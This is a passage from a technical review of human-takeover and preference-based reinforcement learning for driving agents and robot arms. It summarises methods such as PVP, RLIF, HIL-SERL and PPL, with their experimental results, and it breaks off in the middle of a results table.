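Peng and colleagues also surveyed the supervisors, five students aged 20 to 30 who all had driving licences and video game experience. The students practised until they had completed at least ten successful drives. They then trained agents with four methods in random order and scored each method from 1 to 5 on compliance (how well the agent did what they intended), performance (how fast it learned and how well it solved the task) and stress (where a high score means they felt relaxed).

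| | HG-DAgger | IWR | HACO | PVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Performance | 2.2 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| Stress | 3.2 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 4.7 |

HACO was the most tiring, which fits its jerky steering. The difference in stress between PVP and IWR is too small to be meaningful with five people. None of the four methods involved comparing clips, so the study doesn't show whether supervising a car is more or less tiring than comparing them.

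### From the simulator to real machines

In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) tried this family of methods on two real robots, a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery vehicle. They added a behaviour-cloning term to PVP, so the policy is trained both to choose high-value actions and to stay close to the person's actions. The robots started with untrained policies and received no reward. Training took 2,000 steps at five per second, or about seven minutes of supervision, and finished within 15 minutes including computing time.

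The wheeled robot learned to drive down a corridor using camera and depth images. It had to avoid obstacles and pedestrians, and stop when someone stepped out in front of it. Both robots also learned to follow a person around a car park, while separate software located the person in the image. The baseline was behavior cloning on about 2,000 steps of human driving, and each figure comes from 20 trials.

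| Task | Cloning | With takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor: drive straight | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Corridor: avoid fixed obstacles | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Corridor: avoid a walking person | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Corridor: emergency stop | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Following, legged robot: sharp turn | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Following, wheeled robot: sudden stop | 0.45 | 0.85 |

The sharp turn illustrates the argument for takeovers. The person being followed never made such a turn during training. The robot rarely loses sight of that person in human demonstrations, so the robot trained to imitate demonstrations could not recover when this happened. The robot trained with takeovers had made the same mistake during training, and someone had shown it how to recover.

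These results show that takeovers can work with noisy cameras and real motors, and in very little time. No other takeover method was tested on the robots, so it's unclear which part of this one was responsible. The only comparison with HACO and PVP was in MetaDrive and used a simulated human, a trained policy that stepped in whenever it assigned the agent's action a low probability. In that comparison, the new method needed fewer interventions than PVP. The paper doesn't report how many collisions occurred while the robots trained, and after training the wheeled robot failed two of its 20 trials with a walking person.

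A separate group trained a real vehicle on campus roads among pedestrians and cyclists. *From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended PVP to predict a range of values for each action instead of a single number. The vehicle drove for 100,000 steps under supervision, which the paper puts at about two hours, though at ten steps per second it would be nearly three. Takeovers became rarer, rose again when the traffic got more complicated at around 50,000 steps, and had stopped by about 80,000. The vehicle then completed its training route and drove on a second one, but the paper gives only example manoeuvres as evidence, without a success rate. In simulation, the group's own run of PVP reached a success rate of 0.80, which supports the original result.

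### What the agent takes from its teacher

All these methods treat the person's action as correct. PVP gives a clumsy swerve the same +1 as a smooth correction, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that poor human driving damages learning. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *HAIM-DRL* that imitation rarely outperforms its source. Their takeover method also penalizes the agent for disrupting the traffic behind it, for example by braking suddenly. A driver in trouble is likely to neglect the effect on that traffic.

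Human performance tends to limit the agent's, though not strictly, and most of the driving agents had not reached that limit. The people in the MetaDrive studies completed 97% or 98% of their drives, while the agents they trained with HACO or PVP completed at most 92%. More takeovers might close that gap, but they do little to push the agent past human performance. Methods that surpass their human teachers generally need another measure of success, such as a reward for completing the task.

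Agreement with the person is also a poor measure of success. PVP treats every step without a takeover as acceptable, although the person may have missed a mistake. A takeover may also reflect the person's preference rather than a mistake by the agent. Li and colleagues show a case in which the agent could pass a slower vehicle on either side, and HACO gave much higher values to passing on the right, which matched the person's habit. If the person takes over whenever the agent tries the left, PVP labels that action −1, even if it would have got the car safely to its destination.

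## Takeovers combined with reinforcement learning on robots

A takeover provides data on how the person steered and when they intervened. PVP learns mostly from the steering, whether or not the person steers well. The timing may be more reliable, because people can often see that a robot is about to fail even if they can't do the task well themselves. An agent that learns from the timing, or from a reward for finishing the task, could in principle outperform the person who corrects it. Several groups have tried this since 2023, mostly with robot arms.

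### Learning from the moment of the takeover

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who notices a collision late and slams on the brakes. An agent that imitates takeovers also learns to slam on the brakes, when it should learn to avoid that situation.

RLIF therefore gives a reward of −1 to the step just before an intervention and 0 to every other step, regardless of how good the correction was. After intervening, the person may steer for a few steps or return control immediately. All the steps go into a replay buffer, and an ordinary off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions its current policy did not choose, maximises the total reward. Luo and colleagues use RLPD, a variant of SAC that mixes old recordings with new experience.

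The penalty also lowers the value of the earlier decision that led to it. Suppose a car enters a bend too fast and, whatever it does next, reaches the penalised step ten steps later. With γ = 0.99, entering fast has a value of −0.99¹⁰, or about −0.90, while entering slowly and finishing without a takeover has a value of 0. If the car could still avoid the penalised step from halfway round the bend, entering fast would have a value close to 0, because the algorithm calculates the value of each step on the assumption that the agent acts well afterwards. PVP passes only the +1 back to earlier steps, so it does not penalise the earlier decision in this way.

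This reward does not describe the task, so a robot that does nothing gets the best possible score as long as the person doesn't take over. The person therefore has to treat idleness as a mistake and intervene.

Luo and colleagues prove a bound on how good the resulting agent is. They describe the person with two policies: π_exp is how the person steers, and π_ref stands for their judgement of what the agent should do. The person intervenes with probability β when the agent's action is worse than it should be by more than a tolerance δ, and with probability 1 − β otherwise. Let V be the expected return of a policy under the true reward, which the agent never sees, V* the best possible return, and π̃ the policy that best avoids interventions. Then

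$$V^*-V^{\tilde\pi}\le\min\bigl(V^*-V^{\text{ref}},\;V^*-V^{\text{exp}}\bigr)+\frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where ε is the share of states in which π̃ departs from the person's steering or from the reference policy, whichever share is larger. For imitation in the style of DAgger, the same analysis puts V* − V^exp in place of the minimum.

Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so the best possible return is 100. Suppose also that the reference policy would earn 90 and the person's own steering would earn 82. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, the last term is 5. RLIF guarantees a return of at least 85, which is more than the person achieves, while imitation guarantees at least 77.

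The proof assumes that the learning algorithm finds the policy that best avoids interventions, and that β is above 0.5. It also assumes that the person's own steering would not trigger an intervention, which rules out very bad steering. In the proof, an action counts as a trigger if its value is more than δ below that of the reference policy's action, so a person who never triggers an intervention can fall short of the reference policy by at most δ/(1 − γ), or 10 in the example. The most interesting case is a person who judges well but steers badly, and evidence for that case has to come from experiments.

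### Good timing with bad steering

The main experiments simulated humans with a trained policy that did the steering and a separately trained value function that determined when to step in, so Luo and colleagues could vary the two skills independently. The scores below are for a two-legged walking task, where a reference expert scores 100. The percentages use the same scale to rate the steering policy and the policy whose recordings trained the value function.

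| Steering | Timing from 10% data | Timing from 60% data | Timing from 110% data |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 110% | 79 | 86 | 109 |
| About 20% | 34 | 67 | 103 |

When the timing was good, replacing excellent steering with very poor steering lowered the score by only 6 points. Replacing good timing with bad timing lowered it by 30 points even with excellent steering, and the results varied enormously between runs. Steering mattered more when the timing was bad, as very poor steering then lowered the score from 79 to 34.

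HG-DAgger scored 12 with the 20% steering. RLIF scored 19 when the simulated human stepped in at random moments, so on this task the success came from the timing, not the learning algorithm. Timing mattered less for a one-legged Hopper. With steering rated at 15%, random interventions led to a score of 75, compared with 108 for well-timed ones.

These agents clearly performed better than the steering they received, but it is less clear that they surpassed the judgement used to decide when to intervene. The value function behind the best timing came from recordings of a policy that scored about 110, and the agents ended at 103 to 109. For the walking task, RLIF's replay buffer also started with ten recordings from an expert-level policy, with the rewards removed. A person who could only walk the robot at 20% could not have supplied those recordings. The experiment shows that RLIF can produce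 good behaviour when interventions are well judged, but it does not establish whether real people judge them that well.

A smaller test on a real robot arm suggests that some do. An experienced operator supervised the arm and took over by touching a 3D mouse, a knob that controls movement in all directions. Training began from five imperfect demonstrations. After six rounds, which took 20 minutes including resets and computing, the arm fitted a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm in all 20 test trials. After seven rounds on another task, it unfolded a cloth in 95% of trials.

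### Adding a reward for success

HIL-SERL, the best-known system of this kind, uses a task reward. Luo, Xu and colleagues described it in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which *Science Robotics* published in 2025.

An operator first steers the arm by remote control while the software saves about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. These examples train a classifier to recognise from camera images whether the task is complete, usually with over 95% accuracy. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations. The arm then practises by itself, with a reward of 1 when the classifier detects success and 0 otherwise, while the operator watches and takes over when necessary.

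The software keeps one buffer for demonstrations and another for practice. It stores the agent's own steps only in the practice buffer and the person's corrections in both. RLPD draws half of every training batch from each buffer, as PVP does with human and agent steps.

Luo and colleagues recommend short, specific corrections. They warn against long takeovers that finish the task, because the agent then overestimates the value of its own earlier steps, as HACO's agent did when takeovers carried no penalty. Besides the operator, a low-level controller provides protection during training by limiting the arm's movements when it touches things, so the agent can try random actions safely. The researchers report that training did not damage the delicate computer parts.

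The tasks include assembling a computer motherboard and an IKEA shelf. The baseline is behaviour cloning trained on the same number of human episodes. Cycle time is the time one attempt takes.

| Task | Training (hours) | Success, cloning | Success, HIL-SERL | Cycle time, cloning (s) | Cycle time, HIL-SERL (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Fit solid-state drive | 1 | 79% | 100% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
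| Pick up and plug in USB cable | 2.5 | 26% | 100% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Clip cable in place | 1.25 | 95% | 100% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Shelf, first side panel | 2 | 77% | 100% | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| Shelf, second side panel | 1.75 | 79% | 100% | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Shelf, top panel | 1 | 35% | 100% | 8.9 | 2.4 |

Across all the tasks, HIL-SERL succeeded on average about twice as often as cloning, and its attempts were 1.8 times as fast. When the researchers chained the shelf policies together, HIL-SERL built the whole shelf in ten out of ten trials, while cloning did so in one.

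The speed comes from the discount factor γ. If the arm takes ten actions per second and γ is 0.99, a success after 4.8 seconds is worth 0.62 at the start of the attempt, and one after 8.3 seconds is worth only 0.43. Training therefore favors dropping the pauses and detours in the demonstrations, while a cloned policy reproduces them.

The operator takes over less often as the success rate rises, but can still control a large share of the training. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, ran HIL-SERL on five tasks with a different arm. It reached an average success rate of 84%, and the person controlled 54% of the training steps, ranging from 39% when moving a ring to 77% when folding a towel. Their result is a useful check on the perfect scores, although they were testing HIL-SERL as a baseline for their own system and may have tuned it less carefully than its developers did.

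HIL-SERL's gains come from the demonstrations and the success reward as well as from takeovers. One of its tasks, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, used 30 demonstrations and no live corrections. But the reward is not enough by itself. Lin and colleagues also trained SERL, HIL-SERL's predecessor, which has the reward but no corrections. Within the same training time, it never succeeded at moving the ring or folding the towel.

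Software can also provide the help. In Lin and colleagues' own system, a learned scheduler switches between letting the agent act, steering the arm back to a demonstrated path, and running a program built from movement routines for the task. Average success rose to 90%, and the person controlled only 0.8% of steps. However, some form of assistance still controlled 56% of steps, and when the researchers removed the task program on two tasks, the agent failed completely on both.

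### Guidance that fades as the agent improves

HIL-SERL keeps training on old human corrections even after the agent has found something better. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a number β(s) between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly human guidance counts in state s. Mo and colleagues call this number a gate, but it does not determine who controls the robot.

The agent learns from a success reward much as in HIL-SERL, but its policy also has to minimise an extra loss in the states where someone took over:

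$$\beta(s)\bigl(\lVert a-a_h\rVert-\lVert a-a_n\rVert\bigr)$$

Here a is the action the current policy proposes, a_h is the person's action and a_n the one the person rejected. Lowering this loss moves the policy towards a_h and away from a_n. The software trains the gate towards

$$\beta(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(Q(s,a_h)-Q(s,a))}}$$

in takeover states, and towards 0 everywhere else. The Q-values come from a network called the critic. If the critic rates both actions equally, the target is 0.5. It is higher while the person's action still looks better, and lower once the agent's does.

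A successful attempt earns a total reward of 1, so the two Q-values should rarely differ by more than about 1. The target then stays between roughly 0.27 and 0.73. The formula therefore reduces the person's influence when the agent outperforms them but does not eliminate it.

Mo and colleagues compared six methods on a real arm. The success rates below come from tests without a person.

| Method | Press a bell | Push a ball | Move a sandbag |
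|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HACO | 0% | 6% | 4% |
| PVP, modified | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| HIL-SERL | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| SILRI | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |

HG-DAgger and HACO, which don't use the task reward, did worst. HIL-SERL almost always pressed the bell but mostly failed at the two harder tasks, where friction or a soft, shifting load makes the outcome hard to predict. SILRI combines reinforcement learning with a second policy that imitates the corrections, and it did about as well as OHP-RL on the sandbag task.

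In a further test, the operator moved the arm out of danger without bringing it closer to the goal. SILRI's success rate with the sandbag dropped from 66% to 30%, and OHP-RL's from 68% to 52%. SILRI's rate fell more because it imitates the operator's corrections, which no longer showed how to do the task.

The gate's benefit seems to come mostly from letting the guidance fade outside takeover states, rather than from the critic's comparison of actions, at least on the easy bell task. A constant β of 0.5 gave 76% success. When the researchers trained the gate towards 0.5 in takeover states and 0 elsewhere, without using the critic to compare actions, success returned to 100%, although a press took 3.0 seconds instead of 2.4. Without the reinforcement learning objective, success was only 34%.

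Mo and colleagues present their method as a way to explore safely. They show that the trained arm approaches the bell from above, while an arm trained without the guidance tends to come in from the side and could tip the bell over. They do not count unsafe contacts, so their evidence for safety is limited to example paths.

### Clumsy takeovers on a humanoid robot

Even a skilled operator finds it hard to take over smoothly on a humanoid robot with jointed hands. *ROVE* (2026), by a team from XPENG Robotics and three universities, uses a robot for which each action consists of 50 numbers controlling the body and hands. The starting policy is a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements.

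When a supervisor expects a failure, they pause the robot. An operator wearing a virtual-reality headset and motion-capture equipment copies the robot's pose as closely as possible and then takes control. Operators often then hesitate, pull a hand back, or carry on from the bad position. HG-DAgger imitates all of these behaviors, and on both test tasks it ended up performing worse than a policy trained only on the original demonstrations.

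ROVE divides each takeover into an adaptation stage, in which the operator gets used to the robot's position, and a recovery stage, in which the task moves forward again. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and a failed attempt carries a penalty of 500. ROVE also applies the 500 penalty at the end of the adaptation stage, so training treats both the agent's mistake and the operator's fumbling as leading to failure, and only the recovery as worth copying. Moving this penalty to the start of the takeover lowered success at erasing a whiteboard from 65% to 50%, though with 20 trials that is a difference of three successes.

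The recordings mix good and bad attempts from similar positions, so an average would undervalue positions from which a good operator can recover. ROVE instead fits its value function with an asymmetric squared error, which gives weight τ to outcomes better than the estimate and 1 − τ to worse ones. Suppose half the attempts from some position end with a total of −100 and half with −600. The ordinary average is −350, but with τ = 0.9 the estimate settles at −150, where the weighted distances to the two outcomes are equal (0.9 × 50 = 0.1 × 450).

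The software then scores short sequences of actions by how much they improve the robot's expected outcome and marks the top 30% as good. The policy trains on all the sequences, with these marks included, and at test time the software steers it towards actions like those marked good. The policy can therefore learn from bad recordings without imitating them.

Over three rounds of practice and takeovers, ROVE's success rate rose from 45% to 80% at erasing the whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at putting bread in a toaster. The toaster figures come from 30 trials. ROVE updates its policy between rounds, not while the robot moves. Its value function was also trained on videos of people, so takeovers were again only one source of the improvement.

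### Late takeovers and cautious exploration

RLIF needs people to step in at the right moment, and *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently they do. Two operators watched 100 videos of robot failures five times each and marked when they would take over. For both operators, the timing of more than half of the interventions varied by over ten frames, or a third of a second. In 13% of cases, the less consistent operator's marks differed by more than 3.3 seconds. Attempts in RLIF's robot experiments lasted at most five seconds, so an error that large could cause RLIF to penalize almost any step.

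With such timing, the same action sometimes leads to a penalty and sometimes doesn't. An ordinary Q-value gives only the average return. GAINS estimates the whole distribution of possible returns and discards the highest estimates when it updates that distribution. At each step it samples several actions from the policy and carries out the one with the best estimated returns in the lower part of its distribution.

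For example, suppose one action returns 8 four times out of five and −2 otherwise, while another always returns 5. The first has the higher average, 6 against 5, but it averages only 4 over the worse half of its outcomes, so a rule that compares averages over the worse half picks the second, safer action. The reward in GAINS is +10 for success and −1 for a safety violation or for the step before an intervention, so such a rule steers the agent away from violations and interventions.

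GAINS has the clearest measure of unsafe exploration among these methods, but only in simulation. It counts a violation when the arm leaves the workspace, exceeds a speed limit or hits itself. Human operators chose when to take over, and trained policies controlled the robot during takeovers. On a box-arranging task, GAINS reached 94% success, and its final policy caused no violations. Removing the cautious choice of actions added an average of 28 violations during training and lowered success. Weakening the effect of the success reward on learning reduced both violations and success, because the agent became overly cautious.

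On two real arms, one picking up a spoon and the other inserting a USB plug, GAINS reached over 90% success within 35 to 60 minutes. The success rate covers the last ten training attempts, and any attempt with a takeover counts as a failure. Zhang and colleagues gave RLIF the same success reward for a fair comparison, but RLIF still did poorly with the plug. They suspect that late or inaccurate takeovers were the cause, since the operator couldn't always see the plug well.

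They also tried RLIF with its original reward on a simulated cabinet door. It kept up for about 3,000 steps and then quickly got worse, because it had learned mainly to avoid interventions. The success reward prevents this because an idle robot never earns it.

### Whether the agent surpasses its corrector

The most direct evidence that a real robot can outperform its human teacher concerns speed. In both of GAINS's real-robot tasks, the trained agent finished faster than the average of 20 human demonstrations. The HIL-SERL paper likewise describes its method's cycle times as superhuman on almost all of its tasks.

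In these comparisons, though, the human controls the robot remotely, often with a 3D mouse and little sense of touch. Most people can easily plug in a USB cable by hand. The agents have surpassed people's ability to operate the robot, which is what matters for a robot in a factory, but that is much easier than surpassing human skill at the task itself.

In HIL-SERL, OHP-RL and GAINS, improvement also depends on a reward for success, and practising with that reward lets the agent find movements nobody showed it. However, errors in detecting success can then affect what the agent learns. If a classifier accepts a half-inserted plug, the agent will learn to insert it halfway. HIL-SERL's operators collect extra examples to correct such errors. The original RLIF takes its reward only from the timing of takeovers, so its agent can perform better than the person steers but still depends on their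 judgement of when to take over.

None of this shows that takeovers lead to better final performance than segment comparisons. RLIF, OHP-RL, ROVE and GAINS have no preference-based baseline on the same robot, and HIL-SERL describes its baselines as imitation learning and earlier reinforcement learning methods. OHP-RL uses "preference" to mean preferring the person's action to the agent's in a single state, not choosing between two segments. A proper control would start a preference-based agent from the same demonstrations, on the same arm with the same protective controller, and have the operator spend the hour or two of supervision comparing segments instead of taking over.

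## Turning one takeover into many comparisons

A person who takes the wheel and steers left shows that they prefer going left to what the agent was about to do. A learning algorithm can use this implied comparison much as it uses a rater's choice between two clips. Several recent methods draw dozens of comparisons from one takeover.

### A takeover as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe many kinds of human input with a single formula. Each input is a choice c from a set of options C, and a function ψ translates every option into something the robot could do. If r is the reward the person has in mind, they choose c with probability

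$$P(c\mid r,C)=\frac{e^{\beta r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{\beta r(\psi(c'))}}$$

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost never choose the worse one.

In a segment comparison, the options are the two segments, and with β = 1 the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model. With other inputs, the options are implicit. For example, a person can switch a robot off, which leaves it standing still, or do nothing, which lets it carry out its plan. Switching it off therefore gives the robot evidence that its plan was worse than standing still. If a person supplies an improved version of the robot's movement, Jeon and colleagues compare it only with the original.

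A takeover has features of both cases. The person could have let the agent continue, and they supply an action of their own to replace the agent's. In a variant of the formula, Q-values take the place of rewards, so that it can score single actions. The probability that the person prefers their own action a_h to the agent's action a_n is then

$$P(a_h\succ a_n\mid s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(Q(s,a_h)-Q(s,a_n))}}$$

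Suppose the software assigns equal probability to two explanations of a driver's wishes. In the first, the driver wants to keep clear of a cone, and steering left is worth 2 more than steering right. In the second, the driver likes the right-hand side of the road, and steering right is worth 1 more. The driver takes over and steers left. With β = 1, this action has a probability of 0.88 under the first explanation and 0.27 under the second, so the probability of the first explanation rises from 50% to 77%. With β = 5, it rises to 99%. If β overstates how careful people are, the software will treat a single slip of the hand as almost conclusive evidence.

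The formula also depends on knowing which options the person was choosing between. A supervisor sees the car drift and guesses what will happen next, without seeing the steering angle the agent proposes, so they may reject something the agent wasn't going to do. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person can infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

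However, a comparison relies less on the person's skill than imitation does. Behaviour cloning assumes the person's action was right, while a comparison assumes only that it was better than the agent's. A late, clumsy swerve is poor driving, but it is still better than hitting the cone. A comparison also gives less information than a demonstration. In Jeon and colleagues' illustration, a comparison rules out half of the possible rewards, and a demonstration rules out more because the person chose it over every other path.

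All these inputs give probabilities for the same unknown reward, so software can learn from several kinds of input together by multiplying those probabilities, provided each input depends only on the reward. In the environments Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were the most informative input at first, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning.

### Copying a correction into the predicted future

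An early takeover keeps the car out of the dangerous states that the agent most needs to learn about. Predictive Preference Learning (PPL), a method from Cai and colleagues, uses predictions to make up for this missing experience.

Once a second (every ten steps), the software predicts where the car will go if it repeats its proposed action. It draws this path on the screen, in green if it is safe and in red if it ends in a collision. The person then decides whether to take over for the next ten steps. The preview partly answers the objection that supervisors have to guess which action they are rejecting, although a real agent would adjust its steering along the way instead of repeating one action.

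At each step of a takeover, the software stores the person's action for behaviour cloning. It also computes the action the agent would have taken, predicts the next L states under that action, and stores the comparison "the person's action is better than the agent's" for the current state and each predicted one. Suppose the car is 0.8 metres from the right edge of the road and would drift 0.2 metres closer at every step. The person steers left, the agent would have steered right, and L is 4.

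| State | Distance to the edge | Did the car get there? | Stored comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.8 m | Yes | Left better than right |
| 0.1 seconds later | 0.6 m | No | Left better than right |
| 0.2 seconds later | 0.4 m | No | Left better than right |
| 0.3 seconds later | 0.2 m | No | Left better than right |
| 0.4 seconds later | 0 m | No | Left better than right |

One step of steering has produced five comparisons, and a ten-step takeover produces 50. PVP would have labelled only the actions in the states the car reached. The person made only one of these five judgements. The other four rest on assumptions in the software, including one about what the agent would do at the edge of the road.

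PPL trains the policy directly, without a reward model or a Q-function. With a⁺ for the person's action, a⁻ for the agent's, and S(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the loss is

$$L(\pi)=-\mathbb E_{\text{pairs}}\Bigl[\ln S\bigl(\beta\ln\pi(a^+\mid s)-\beta\ln\pi(a^-\mid s)\bigr)\Bigr]-\mathbb E_{\text{takeovers}}\bigl[\ln\pi(a_h\mid s)\bigr]$$

The first term is a Bradley-Terry loss that uses log action probabilities in place of summed rewards. The second is ordinary behaviour cloning on the states the person drove through.

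Suppose that at the edge of the road, the current policy is three times as likely to steer right as left. With β = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, this comparison adds −ln S(0.1 × ln ⅓), or 0.75, to the loss. If training makes the policy nine times as likely to steer left as right, the comparison still adds 0.59. With β = 1, its contribution would have dropped from 1.39 to 0.11. With a small β, training therefore keeps pushing the two probabilities apart long after the policy has come to prefer steering left.

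The first term depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so it can be low even when both probabilities are small. A policy that steers left with probability 0.02 and right with probability 0.002 has a lower preference loss than one with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, even though it does something else about 98% of the time. Behaviour cloning counters this by raising the probability of the person's action itself.

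### Results in the first 10,000 steps

Five students took part in the human experiments after practicing in the same way as PVP's supervisors. In MetaDrive, every method that used takeovers had 10,000 environment steps. The figures are averages over five training runs, each with 50 test drives on unfamiliar roads.

| Method | Steps under human control | Test success |
|---|---|---|
| PPL | 2,900 | 76% |
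| PVP | 4,900 | 46% |
| Thrifty-DAgger | 3,200 | 45% |
| Ensemble-DAgger | 3,800 | 36% |
| IWR | 5,200 | 23% |
| HACO | 6,300 | 11% |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 6,900 | 1% |
| Behaviour cloning | 20,000 | 0% |

The human expert succeeded on 95% of drives. Another imitation method, GAIL, reached 14% with 20,000 steps of human driving and a million steps of its own practice.

PPL performed much better than PVP with about 40% less steering, but the person still had to watch all 10,000 steps of the 12-minute session. Cai and colleagues argue that the preview makes watching less tiring because supervisors no longer have to imagine where the car is heading. That is plausible, but they don't report measuring it.

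Tests with a simulated human help separate the effect of the preview from that of the learning method. The simulated human was a trained policy that took over from any agent whose predicted path led to a crash, left the road or was too slow. PPL reached 80% success after 6,000 steps, with the simulated human in control for 1,200 of them. PVP reached 56% after 10,000 steps, with the simulated human in control for 2,500. Since the same rule triggered takeovers for both methods, the copied comparisons must account for much of the difference.

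These experiments measure how quickly an agent learns at the start more than how good it eventually becomes. In Peng and colleagues' own study, PVP had 40,000 steps and succeeded on 81% to 92% of test drives, depending on the control device. The results also give little information about safety, because the tables contain no collision counts and the graph of safety cost during training covers only PPL.

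PPL had mixed results on two simulated robot-arm tasks, again with a simulated human. It learned to wipe a table with 80% success, with the expert in control for 200 of 2,000 steps. PVP reached 58%, with the expert in control for 2,300 of 4,000 steps. On a harder task, placing a metal ring over a peg, the copied comparisons helped PPL succeed 51% of the time, compared with 35% for PVP, but they didn't reduce the expert's work, since both methods needed about 48,000 steps of expert control.

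### Which part of the method does the work

Cai and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of PPL in MetaDrive, with the simulated human and 10,000 steps.

| Version | Test success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 81% |
| Simple physics model makes the predictions | 78% |
| Random action in place of the person's | 45% |
| Cloning loss only | 42% |
| Random action in place of the agent's | 38% |
| Cloning on the copied actions, without comparisons | 36% |
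| Preference loss only | 4% |

The preference loss fails when used alone, as one would expect from its dependence on a ratio, and the simulated human had to steer for 5,800 steps. Cloning alone does much better but reaches only about half the success rate of the full method.

The most revealing version cloned the copied actions. It received the same predicted states as the full method but did slightly worse than cloning on real states alone. The person steered left when the car was 0.8 metres from the edge, and that exact angle is unlikely to be right at 0.2 metres. Cloning still trains the policy to reproduce the angle there, while a comparison only trains it to prefer that angle to steering right.

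The form of the comparison loss also affects performance. Direct preference optimisation did as well as PPL's own loss, with 80% success, but it required a reference policy trained on another 10,000 expert steps. Adding IPO or SLiC-HF, two other preference losses from the language-model literature, to the cloning loss gave only 35% and 32% success, which was worse than using the cloning loss alone.

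The predictions don't have to be very accurate. The version with the simple physics model treated all other traffic as standing still, which is nearly true over less than half a second. When Cai and colleagues added random errors of up to a quarter the size of the predicted state, PPL still beat every baseline in driving and table wiping. On the ring task, it beat them only with errors of up to an eighth.

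### How far ahead to copy

The horizon L determines how many predicted states receive a copied comparison. The comparisons miss the dangerous states if L is too small and become wrong if it is too large. For example, when a person swerves left to avoid a cone, the car would be level with the cone or past it a second later. A long horizon would teach the agent to swerve left there too, which could send the car into the next lane.

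A theorem by Cai and colleagues expresses this trade-off. It limits how far the agent's expected return J(π) can fall below the person's, J(π_h):

$$J(\pi_h)-J(\pi)\le\frac{U}{1-\gamma}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon+4(\beta M+\ln 2)\,\delta_{\text{pref}}}{2\beta}+\frac{\beta M^2}{8}}+2\,\delta_{\text{dist}}\right)$$

Here δ_dist measures how much the states in the preference data differ from those the agent visits, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the same scale, δ_pref measures how much the copied pairs of actions differ from the pairs that the person and the agent would have produced in the predicted states. The number ε is the remaining training error, U is the largest difference in value between two actions in one state, and M limits how much more probable one action can be than another. A longer horizon should lower δ_dist, because the data cover more of the agent's likely future, but it raises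 δ_pref.

The theorem explains why a best horizon should exist, but its bound is too loose to find that horizon. The gap can never exceed U/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only while the large bracket stays below 1. With β = 0.1, M = 2, no training error and perfect coverage of the agent's states, the bracket is 0.48 when δ_pref is 0.01 and 0.97 when δ_pref is 0.05. Slightly inaccurate labels can therefore remove almost any guarantee. The coverage term is also hard to reduce, because a competent driver spends most of its time in states where nobody took over, and the preference data leave out these states whatever the horizon.

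In the MetaDrive tests, success rose as the horizon L increased from 2 to 4 (0.4 seconds), then declined. Any value from 3 to 5 gave a better agent after 10,000 steps than PVP did after 15,000, so the exact choice isn't critical in that environment. The ring task used a horizon of 6, and a new task would presumably need its own search.

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they tested PPL only in simulation and that it assumes the person always knows the best action and performs it accurately. Copying makes a mistake more harmful, since one bad correction becomes five bad comparisons. The baselines all imitate a person or learn from takeovers, and none learns a reward from segment comparisons. The results therefore show that comparisons are a good way to use takeovers, but not whether takeovers produce better comparisons than a rater who is shown two clips.

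### Pairing a rejected plan with the real correction

The copied labels in PPL are guesses about states that nobody visited. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, avoid this guesswork with PHIL, a system they tested on a real robot arm. The arm's policy plans 30 actions at a time, or 1.5 seconds of movement, and replans every half second. The operator wears a headset that shows the gripper's planned path as coloured dots in the real workspace. If the plan looks wrong, they take over by holding a trigger on a hand controller.

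The policy keeps planning during the takeover, but the arm doesn't carry out its plans. The software pairs each rejected plan with the 30 actions the arm took starting at the same moment. The operator releases the trigger when they like the latest plan, so the software doesn't count that plan as rejected.

For example, a three-second takeover that begins just as the policy makes a plan includes six plans. The operator accepts the last one, which leaves five comparisons. Both sides of each comparison start from a state the arm reached, and the better side is a movement the arm actually made. The correction may include some actions the policy took after the operator released control, so the label is not always purely human.

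PHIL fine-tunes the policy to imitate its original demonstrations and to have a lower imitation loss on the corrections than on the rejected plans. Jiang and colleagues tested it on a diffusion policy, which forms a plan by removing noise from random numbers, and on X-VLA, a pretrained vision-language-action model. With five episodes of corrections per condition, the diffusion policy's average success rate was 70.3% with PHIL and 44.0% with HG-DAgger. For X-VLA, the figures were 76.9% and 57.8%.

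Only the PHIL operators had the preview, so this comparison changes both the preview and the preference loss. Jiang and colleagues therefore also tested each separately, using the diffusion policy and the fewest demonstrations. Operators with the preview made the "early" corrections, and operators who watched only the arm made the "late" ones. Each success rate comes from 25 attempts.

| Training | Corrections | Pick up banana | Fold towel | Cook carrot | Put lemon in drawer |
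|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after demonstrations | None | 36% | 24% | 4% | 0% |
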